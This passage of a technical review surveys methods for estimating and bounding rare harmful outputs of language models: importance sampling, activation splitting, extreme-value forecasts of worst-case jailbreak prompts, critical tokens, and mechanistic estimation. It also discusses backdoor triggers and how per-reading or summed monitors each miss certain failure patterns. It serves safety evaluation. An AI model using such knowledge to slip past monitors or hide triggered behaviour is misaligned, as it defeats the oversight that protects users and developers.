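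The algorithm estimates the target's probability under this fitted distribution, so the result depends on how well the fit describes activations far outside the sample. Parulekar and Liu varied the fit for 12 targets on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model. With the standard fit, one of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. Fits with thinner tails produced more underestimates of this size, six with ten degrees of freedom and 11 with a Gaussian. Three degrees of freedom produced none. A fit that made the components extreme together also eliminated the standard fit's one large underestimate. On two other input distributions, the choice of fit made little difference.

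A further problem is that the algorithm can move to activation vectors that no text would produce. Recombined activations have the same defect.

### Two rankings

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on the same models and input distributions as Parulekar and Liu, but the two studies reached different rankings. The table gives the average losses for the four-layer model; lower is better.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, adjusted estimates | Parulekar and Liu, equal penalties | Parulekar and Liu, underestimates penalised more |
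|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, whole input | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting in activation space | Not tested | 28 | 4,547 |
| Best constant guess | 2.62 | Not reported | Not reported |

Wu and Hilton's loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Importance sampling then did best for all three models, with token-by-token tilting ahead in the one-layer model and whole-input tilting ahead in the two larger ones. Even the best average in the table, 1.48, equals the loss for a single estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times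 too high.

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more or less heavily than overestimates. With equal penalties, splitting did best for the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, recombination did best for all three, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

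The loss in the last column is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's, yet importance sampling falls from first place to last. This may be partly because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the recombination code, which improved recombination's results. But the main difference is how the two papers treat estimates of zero. In the last column, an estimate of zero for a target with probability 10⁻⁷ scores about 300,000, so the averages for importance sampling mostly measure how often its estimate was zero.

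The ranking of splitting and recombination is also less certain than the table suggests. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples of the target, so the probability treated as the true value has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest examples, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under equal penalties. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

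None of these methods is accurate yet. With equal penalties, the best averages for the three models are between 17 and 51, the same as the score of a single estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 110 to 750. A few very bad estimates probably account for much of this, but someone estimating a new probability would not know whether their estimate was one of them.

The tests also cover only very small models, independent input tokens and outputs of a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton point out that the definition can cover more realistic failures. For instance, a second model could be asked whether the first model's code contains bugs, and the event would be that its answer ends with "yes". Neither paper tests an event of this kind.

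### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues start from a sample of prompts instead of a formula for the input distribution. The model's answers are again sampled, so each prompt has its own probability p of producing a harmful one. They test only m prompts and want to predict the largest p among the n prompts that the model will receive in use.

1. Measure p for each tested prompt, and convert it to ψ = −ln(−ln p), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
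2. Take the ten highest values of ψ. For each, calculate the logarithm of the share of tested prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the ψ at that point back into a probability.

The straight line means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives a worst p of 10⁻⁶ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

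The justification for the straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, once rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. A straight line corresponds to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues assume that ψ belongs to this type and that the ten highest tested values are far enough into the tail for the line to hold. With 100 tested prompts, those ten values are the top tenth of the sample, and the line has to extend from there to one prompt in 90,000.

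The tests of the forecasts used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. Measuring p for every prompt by sampling answers would have taken a lot of computation, so most of the experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which can be computed in a single run of the model.

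The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 tested prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a bell curve fitted to all the tested values of ψ. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

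The fitted bell curve gave too low a value 72% of the time, and the straight line 34%. Even a perfect forecast would look too low about 63% of the time, because the forecast is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the worst of n prompts lies above that level about that often. The straight line is therefore more biased towards high values than it appears from a comparison with the 50% that Jones and colleagues expect of an unbiased method.

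The forecast can still miss a separate group of dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including no such prompt, in which case the ten highest values contain no information about the trick. But the trick would almost certainly appear among 90,000 prompts.

### A forecast without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast directly from the tested prompts. Let F(t) be the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most t. If the prompts in use are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n prompts has a probability of harm above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They replace F with the share observed among the tested prompts, so they need not assume a shape for the tail.

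They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases from their study of wording to a test set and the other 70% to a simulated deployment. The forecasts from the test set closely matched the results in the simulated deployment.

This is weaker evidence about unseen prompts than it appears. The paper describes a random split of the paraphrases and does not mention keeping paraphrases of the same request together. If the split ignored the requests, there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests had some of their 25 paraphrases on each side. In that case, the test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of requests already tested, but does not show whether it works for new requests. A random split of one large pool also almost always gives the two groups similar distributions, except in the far tail.

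In the far tail, the observed shares fall to zero. The test set contains about 2,317 paraphrases. If three of them exceed some threshold t, the formula gives a 73% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will. If none do, it gives a zero chance for any number of new prompts. But finding none among 2,317 independent prompts is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true share of up to 0.13%, which would also give a 73% chance for 1,000 new prompts. The formula therefore cannot estimate the risk of prompts more dangerous than the worst one tested, but the straight line can if its assumption about the tail is right.

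### When the prompts change

Both forecasts assume that tested and future prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption because both sets of prompts came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues also limit their misuse tests to adversaries who do not adapt, but real users can learn from each other which prompts work.

Suppose one prompt in a million uses a trick that succeeds half the time. The trick then adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance that a prompt leads to harm. If someone posts the trick online and one prompt in 1,000 starts to use it, the added risk rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴, although the model has not changed and the original estimate was correct.

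Importance sampling over inputs has an advantage when the mix of prompts changes, because it produces examples of the prompts that cause the failure. If we know how much more common each of these prompts has become, we can reweight the examples and recalculate the probability without running the model again. This works only for tricks that the search found. The activation methods would need activations from the new prompts, and the two forecasts would need a new test sample.

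Wu and Hilton suggest another approach, which is to choose an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in use. But a broad distribution makes each particular trigger extremely rare. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if all tokens were equally likely, one specific string of 20 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, far below the 10⁻⁹ down to which the methods in this section have been tested.

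## Whether neural network failures come from many small deviations or one large one

A search for rare failures collects examples that can show how a network fails. For a sum of random terms, we could measure the largest term's share of each rare total. A network's failure has no predefined terms, so we first have to choose them. This is easiest for generated text, because the model adds one token at a time.

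### Increments along a generated text

Suppose a harmful answer to some prompt has probability p. Let h be the prefix success probability, which here is the chance of a harmful answer given the text so far. Over the course of a harmful answer, h goes from p to 1, so ln h rises from ln p to 0. Each token's increment is the change it makes in ln h. Some increments may be negative, but they always add up to ln(1/p).

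If p is 10⁻⁵, h has to increase tenfold five times. One token may account for about four of those increases, as in the earlier example where "Sure" raised h from 10⁻⁵ to 0.08. Or fifty tokens may each multiply h by 1.26, and then none of them looks decisive.

This measure applies definitions from earlier sections and is not an established result, but it fits the theory well. Given that the event happens, the next token follows an altered distribution that gives more weight to tokens with a high h. The average increment under this distribution is the distribution's relative entropy with respect to the ordinary one. The average increments therefore divide the event's total improbability, ln(1/p), among the positions in the text.

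A token with probability q can multiply h by at most 1/q, because h before the token is the average of its possible values after it, weighted by the probabilities of the next tokens. A token that multiplies h by 10⁴ must therefore have had a probability of 10⁻⁴ or less, whereas each of the fifty tokens could have had a probability as high as 79%. So a large jump always involves a surprising token, while many small increments need not. Some surprising tokens, such as an unusual name, may leave h unchanged.

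Some operators exclude improbable tokens, which limits the size of jumps in h. If every remaining token has a probability of at least 1%, no token can multiply h by more than 100. An event that still has probability 10⁻⁵ after this exclusion then needs at least three tokens that raise h, much as a large insurance total must come from several claims when each claim is capped.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure for models that reason before answering. It tracks how the probabilities of the possible answers change along the text. The measure is the square of the summed changes, divided by both the sum of their squares and the number of steps. Leaving out the division by the number of steps gives an effective number of contributing steps. For log increments in a text of 50 tokens, this number is 50 if all tokens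 contribute equally, and about 1.6 if one token supplies four of five factors of ten and the others share the fifth.

But they apply the formula to probabilities rather than logarithms, which makes a large difference for rare events. If each of fifty tokens multiplies h by 1.26, h is only 0.1 after forty tokens and about 1 after all fifty. The last ten tokens supply 90% of the rise in probability but only a fifth of the rise in its logarithm, so using probabilities makes a steady process look like a late surge.

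The pattern also affects which sampling methods work. Splitting and the weighted ensemble method copy texts that have come partway to the event. If one token accounts for a factor of 10⁴ in the event's rarity, there may be no promising texts to copy before it appears, and these methods still need about 10,000 draws at that point. Liu and colleagues include this effect in their error formula through the variance that each stretch of new text adds to h.

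### Many tiny changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the misclassification to the combined effect of many small changes. Their argument starts from a linear classifier.

1. The classifier's score is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the n input values, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the wᵢ are fixed weights.
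2. Change every input by ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. The score rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|.
3. If the weights have an average size of m, the rise is εmn. It grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no input changes by more than ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If all the weights have size 1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing every value by one step in the right direction raises the score by 590. With random directions, the score typically changes by only about 1.5. The chance that at least 55% of the random changes point the right way is roughly 10⁻³²⁹, but an attacker can calculate the right directions from the weights.

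*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the "currently generally accepted" explanation. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) still presents high dimension as a potential cause for linear classifiers. A small change can flip the classifier's answer if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector.

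Later work raised objections to the linear account. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports experimental evidence for it, but also notes that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption that a deep network is approximately linear near an ordinary input. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so the pieces along a line from an image to its adversarial version can be counted. There were more pieces in that direction than in a random one. Each pixel still changes only slightly, but the effect of one change depends on the others, so the effects do not simply add up.

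A more recent explanation also involves many small effects adding up, but the effects come from overlap between features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different features then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attack can work by perturbing many features that are related to the target only through this overlap. Its three experiments, in toy models and the image classifier ResNet18, suggest that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

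*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, which keeps the interference small. An attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural data. The language model Llama 3 8B, for example, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 tokens. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 64 equally active features each overlap with a target feature by this amount and with the same sign, their combined effect matches that of the target feature at the same strength.

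A failure can instead depend on a single trigger. For example, someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a particular word. The probability of failure is then the probability that the word appears. The Alignment Research Center's imagined "lethality" feature would be a similar trigger inside the network. Testing many small random changes to ordinary prompts would be unlikely to reveal either trigger.

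### Outliers among the activations

A language model's final step computes each token's score as a weighted sum of activations, so the comparison with sums of random terms is more direct. If the activations were independent and Gaussian, an unusually high score would come from many moderate deviations. But Parulekar and Liu describe language model activations as heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers. Making the activations uncorrelated, with equal variances, does not necessarily remove the outliers.

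Their fitted distribution is a Student-t with five degrees of freedom. Under this distribution, the largest component in 65,536 activation vectors with 512 components each would typically be around 58, or 45 standard deviations. If the components were Gaussian, it would be about 5.5 standard deviations. The estimate of 58 comes from the fit, and real activations could be more or less extreme.

The fit also implies that the main way of reaching a high score changes as the score gets more extreme. Suppose the score is the sum of 512 independent, equally weighted components from this distribution. By the formula that Berger and colleagues attribute to Nagaev, many small deviations and one large component contribute equally at about 5.3 standard deviations, where the total probability is about 10⁻⁷. Rarer events come mostly from one large component. Wu and Hilton's test events, with probabilities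 from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, would lie on both sides of this point.

Widening the network moves the changeover only slightly. With 4,096 components, it is at about 5.9 standard deviations, where the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Berger and colleagues show that for a power-law tail with exponent β, which is 5 here, the changeover point eventually grows like √((β − 2) ln n).

Real networks differ from this calculation in at least two ways. First, the models in these tests divide each activation vector by the standard deviation of its components before computing the scores, so with 512 components, none can exceed √511, or about 22.6, ignoring fixed multipliers. Second, many components may be extreme at once because of a single cause, such as a factor that multiplies the whole vector.

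Outliers can therefore bias an estimate in either direction. A Gaussian fit underestimates how often they occur. Recombining parts of different activation vectors can combine outliers that never occur together in the model. Parulekar and Liu attribute that method's overestimates mainly to this kind of distortion.

### Steady errors and critical steps

The same question arises for a task with many steps. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.07% chance of ruining the result, the task succeeds about half the time. It would also succeed about half the time if only ten steps mattered and each had a 6.7% chance of going wrong. Suppose a task twice as long has twice as many critical steps. Both models then predict 25% success, so researchers cannot tell them apart by plotting success against task length. They need to look at what happens within a task.

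Researchers have done this mainly for mathematics problems. They stop the model partway through its reasoning, let it finish many times from that point, and measure how often it reaches the correct answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined correct solutions to competition problems that the model did not always solve. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these solutions contained a sharp rise in the chance of success, and 5% to 41% contained a sharp drop. The paper concludes that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps, but many solutions had no sharp rise.

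A typical choice between tokens seems to matter much less. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, selected 500 positions where a small model was especially uncertain about the next token. They tried every token with a probability of at least 1% and sampled 128 continuations from each. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by 14.1 points at the 90th percentile. These figures may be too high, because if five tokens had the same true success rate of 90%, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about six points.

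Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Cliff Tokens*. They sampled 64 continuations from every token position in 1,610 solutions by seven models. A "cliff token" is one where the estimated chance of success drops by more than 10 percentage points plus an allowance for sampling error, which in practice means at least 18 points. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 solutions. In one example, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations after that were wrong.

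To test whether these tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took incorrect solutions and restarted the model just before or just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the success rate was 60% before the token and 23% after it. For Qwen3-4B on the same set, it was 38% and 36%, but they had only four solutions to test.

Many of the 709 drops cannot be real. The chance of success before a token is an average over the possible next tokens, so a token with probability q can lower it by at most 1 − q. Ko and colleagues call a cliff token deterministic if the model gave it a probability above 99%, so the true drop at such a token is at most one percentage point. By their percentages, about 207 of the 709 tokens are deterministic, and sampling error or some other artefact must explain their estimated drops. But 80 tokens had estimated drops of at least 50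 points, which are far too large for sampling error to explain.

Large drops can also build up gradually. When Ko and colleagues compared only the ends of 16-token stretches, 38% of the stretches they flagged contained no cliff token. Of the solutions with a cliff token, 32% still reached the correct answer.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that the concentration of movement varies more between texts from the same model and task than between models. The most accurate combinations of model and task had more concentrated movement than those with the shortest reasoning. Part of this difference may come from length, because the short texts averaged 56 tokens, and with a checkpoint every 16 tokens, a text of that length has only four steps in which movement could be concentrated. The researchers also used only 16 continuations per checkpoint, and the resulting errors make movement look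 more evenly spread.

Other studies focus on tokens already identified as critical. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports that replacing critical tokens improves accuracy much more than replacing random ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a token of a correct solution is critical if every plausible alternative leads to a wrong answer. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) gives the clearest case of failure at a single point. Its model has to handle numbers with more digits than it saw in training, and an error at the tokens that process the extra digits always produces a wrong answer.

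On balance, mathematical reasoning seems to contain some decisive tokens among many that hardly matter. But the failures studied are common, so the results may not help much to explain how a failure with probability 10⁻⁵ arises. A failure probability of 30% is only about half an order of magnitude below certainty, and that small improbability is divided among all the tokens. A probability of 10⁻⁵ is five orders of magnitude below certainty.

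### Watching each part or the total

Whether a failure comes from many small deviations or one large one determines what kind of monitoring can detect it. Suppose a monitor takes one reading at each of 1,000 steps, and ordinary readings are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One alarm sounds if any reading exceeds 4.5. Another sounds if the sum of the readings exceeds about 85, which is 2.7 times the sum's standard deviation.

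| What happens | Alarm on any single reading | Alarm on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One reading is 7 higher | 99% | 0.7% |
| Every reading is 0.2 higher | 0.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Half are 0.2 higher, half 0.2 lower | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Each alarm almost always misses the pattern that the other catches. Neither works in the last row, but someone who knew which readings should rise and which should fall could detect the change almost every time by reversing the signs of those that should fall before adding them all up. A limit on each reading requires only a threshold, while a limit on the total also requires knowing what to add up.

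For generated text, we should add the increments of ln h, but we can't calculate them without knowing h. A classifier that scores partial texts could be used in place of h, but it might miss a route to harm that was absent from its training data. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting repeated tokens for unreadable stories, which works when the route to failure is known.

### No unique way to divide a network

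Text has a natural order, so the increments are well defined once we fix the model, the tokens and the sampling settings. Inside a network, how we divide a change among features is partly a matter of choice. Suppose a score is the product of two features, each of which can be 0 or 1. If both start at 0 and we switch them on one at a time, the second one accounts for the whole change in either order. Averaging over the orders gives each feature half the credit, but this is a convention, and neither feature has any effect alone.

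Whether a failure looks like one large deviation or many small ones also depends on the choice of coordinates. A vector with one component of 10 and 511 zeros contains a single large deviation. After a suitable rotation, the same vector has 512 components of about 0.44 each. If we rotate the weights in the same way, every score stays the same, so we cannot use the network's output to decide which description is right. Meaningful features may be a better basis, but the answer then depends on how well researchers have identified them.

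Evidence on rare harmful outputs is missing even for text, where the division into steps is clear. The token-by-token measurements above come from problems with checkable answers, in which neither success nor failure was very rare. Repeating them for a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁵ would take many more samples. If h rises by the same factor at each of 50 tokens, measuring it to within 10% at every position takes about 50 million continuations in total. Ko and colleagues used 64 per position.

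Looking only for large jumps would take less computation. A token can multiply h by 100 only if its own probability was 1% or less, so researchers could start with examples of harmful answers and measure h just before and after each token that unlikely. If an answer has no such tokens, h must have risen in smaller steps.

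## What it would take to bound rare harmful outputs

Nearly all the methods for language models described so far produce estimates, which can be thousands of times too low without any warning. A developer who wants to promise that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in a million needs an upper bound. A statistical confidence bound comes from a procedure that sets the bound too low in at most a chosen fraction of uses, such as 5%, whatever the true probability is. A proof deduces the bound from the network's weights and an exact definition of its inputs, so unlucky sampling can't make it too low.

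### What a clean test can certify

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is about exp(−np), which falls below 5% once np exceeds ln 20, or about 3. If none appear, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million trials with no harmful answer. For 10⁻⁹ it takes about three billion, slightly more than the number of messages ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025.

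A model has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true probability of harm is 10⁻⁷, it has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in three million trials. One harmful answer raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. The developer also can't keep changing the model and repeating the test until a version passes. A version with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ passes 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64%.

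The rule also holds only if the judge recognises every harmful answer. If it catches only one in ten, the bound becomes 30/n. Importance sampling might reduce the number of trials needed, but a confidence bound would then require a proven limit on the weights of all harmful answers, including those the sample missed.

The Chernoff bound limits the probability that a score X reaches a to exp(−ka) times the average of exp(kX). It can get around these numbers only if someone proves a limit on that average, because sampling doesn't supply one. Suppose a harm score is 30 with probability 10⁻⁷ and 0 otherwise, and take k = 1 and a = 30. A million samples have a 90% chance of containing only zeros. The sample average of exp(X) is then 1, and the formula gives a limit of e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, which is a million times below the true probability. The true average is about a million, because the rare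 score contributes 10⁻⁷ × e³⁰, and using it gives a correct bound of about 10⁻⁷.

### Large deviation theorems about networks

Most large deviation theorems about neural networks concern a different source of randomness from the one that matters here.

| What is random | Large parameter | Result | Does it limit one trained network's failures over prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights before training | Width of the layers | A rate function for the network's outputs | No |
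| The parameters during training | 1/(step size) | Long-run probabilities of about exp(−energy/step size) | No |
| The training examples | Number of examples | Error on new examples is close to error on training examples | Yes, but very loosely |

Before training, developers fill a network with random weights. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) proves a large deviation principle for the whole function such a network computes on a closed and bounded set of inputs. It applies to fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and a broad class of activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers), including ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) also covers ReLU networks, and *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian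 neural networks* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

These theorems give the chance of drawing weights that produce an unusual function. As Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, drawing random weights differs critically from fixing the weights and drawing random inputs. Suppose one network in a million fails on half of all prompts, and the others never fail. Averaged over networks, the probability of failure on a random prompt is 5 × 10⁻⁷. For the network a developer has built, it is either 0 or 1/2. This is the distinction between annealed and quenched averages, with the weights as the frozen disorder.

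The second row of the table concerns stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps using randomly chosen examples. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) show in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* that, in the long run, the parameters behave like a physical system whose temperature is the step size. The system's energy depends on both the loss and the noise, so the most likely parameters are not always those with the lowest loss. The theorem describes which parameters training tends to reach, but not how often a network with those parameters fails.

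Generalisation bounds concern failures on new inputs. In a simple version, training picks one of K possible networks, and the chosen network makes no errors on n independent examples. The chance that a particular network with error rate p makes no errors on these examples is at most exp(−np). The chance that any of the K networks has an error rate of p or more and still makes no errors is therefore at most K exp(−np). Setting this bound to 5% gives p = (ln K + 3)/n. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has K = 2^(16,000,000), so certifying an error rate of 10⁻⁶ would take about 10¹³ examples. Better generalisation bounds replace K with a smaller measure of complexity. A separate test after training doesn't need such a measure, because the network is already fixed, so K is 1 and three million examples are enough.

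### Explanations scored by their averages

We could try to work out how a network behaves from its internal mechanism instead of testing it on more prompts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, often explain a behaviour with a circuit. This is a small set of components that supposedly performs a task, such as choosing which of two names completes a sentence. To score a circuit, they replace the activations of all other components with averages or with values from different inputs. They then measure how closely the output matches the full network's, and average the result over many examples of the task.

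A low mean relative entropy does not rule out rare failures. A mean of 0.01 could come from a discrepancy of 0.01 on every input, or from one of 10 on a single input in 1,000. Even if the discrepancy is small on every input, the circuit can greatly underestimate the probability of a harmful token. If the full network gives that token a probability of 10⁻³ and the circuit gives it 10⁻⁶, this adds only about 0.006 to the relative entropy. So two networks could match the same circuit almost equally well, even though one produces the harmful token a thousand times as often as the other.

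Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. One circuit chooses between names, one compares years, and one completes the documentation of computer code. The circuits for names and documentation failed to match the model even on some harmless, ordinary examples of their own tasks, which is worse than failing only on strange inputs.

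An explanation can also be the basis of a proof, whose validity does not depend on an average score. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) A lower limit on accuracy is also an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is the kind of result needed to bound rare failures. They compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points.

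The longest proof consists of running the network on every input. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are about 17 million inputs, so this is feasible. For 20-token prompts in the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, there are about 10⁹⁴. Shorter proofs use an understanding of the network to cover many inputs at once, but they tend to certify a lower accuracy than the network has. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits.

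They identified the build-up of small, apparently unstructured errors as a key obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves 1,000 errors of at most 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. Larger networks have more places for such errors to arise, so a proof that works for a small model may give a useless bound for a large one.

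### Deducing a tail probability from the weights

The Alignment Research Center proposes a compromise, which is to explain as much of a network's structure as possible and treat the rest as random. The aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. The case for this approach rests on five premises:

1. A detector can recognise catastrophic outputs. It doesn't have to catch all of them, but it must have a reasonable chance of doing so, and a useful model must be able to avoid triggering it.
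2. Someone can define a distribution of inputs that includes catastrophic ones with some probability, however small.
3. If the model can fail catastrophically, its internal structure contains evidence of how this could happen.
4. An algorithm can turn an explanation of that structure into a probability at least as accurately as sampling could at the same cost.
5. Developers can find the explanation during training for about the same cost as training itself.

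The center doesn't yet know how to build the detector. Its default plan is to give a weaker, trusted AI system more time to examine each output, ask questions and run experiments. If this system has no chance of recognising some kinds of catastrophe, a dangerous model could produce them while the estimated probability stays at zero. For the second premise, the center suggests using the red team, the people who look for inputs that cause failures. Even if they never find one, their search is a random process with some small chance of success, which the algorithm would estimate.

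The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the third premise with a detector that fires only when three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has probability 10⁻⁶, a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes far fewer samples than waiting for all three conditions to occur together. With 100 million samples, we could measure each probability to within about 10% and their product to within about 17%.

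The 10⁻¹⁸ estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion has a property that makes all three true. This raises each condition's probability by only 0.1%, too little to detect in 100 million samples, but it raises the probability of a catastrophe from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹. The explanation therefore has to include the shared cause, even though that cause hardly affects ordinary behaviour. The center's imagined "lethality" feature raises the same problem, and it is still an open question how to measure error so that the score improves when an explanation includes the feature.

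The center states the fourth premise as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. An algorithm receives the network's weights and an explanation that is not much longer than the weights. It should estimate the network's average output in the time needed to run the network N times, with a squared error no larger than that of N random samples. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which the center has not formally defined but which roughly means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples. In an early version of the principle, the explanation could have just contained the answer, so the current version requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

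Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare events. If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives an average squared error of about p/N, while always answering zero gives p². Answering zero is therefore at least as accurate when p is below about 1/N. The center hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

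People would not have to understand the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. The center expects it to be written in a formal language. If producing it takes as much computation as training, as the fifth premise allows, the total computation doubles, which the center considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues tested this approach on fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means and covariances of the activations layer by layer, without running the network. It can also track higher cumulants to account for non-Gaussian activations.

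The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of its method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, which the paper attributes to a lack of optimisation for the hardware.

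The method's advantage was larger for rare events. In 205 random networks, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. At probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, one hundredth of 1/5,695, the typical error was less than 30%. Direct sampling would need about six million runs for the same accuracy. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

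These results are the best evidence so far that an algorithm can estimate small probabilities from a network's weights. However, both the theorem and the error figures concern averages over random networks, so neither limits the error for a particular network. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the center to improve the method, says the center's methods "break down as the depth grows".

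The contest's first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and scored estimates of average outputs rather than rare events. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey written with the help of a language model, refined forms of sampling did best among the published entries. The survey cites a measurement in which the center's third-order method beat sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32. It can't establish which approach is best, because the top-ranked teams published nothing. The second phase uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

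The center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation after each training step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present method would ignore them. The center suspects that extra "advice" could point the algorithm to the right ones, but it has not shown how to produce this advice for a realistic network.

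### Right on average, wrong in each case

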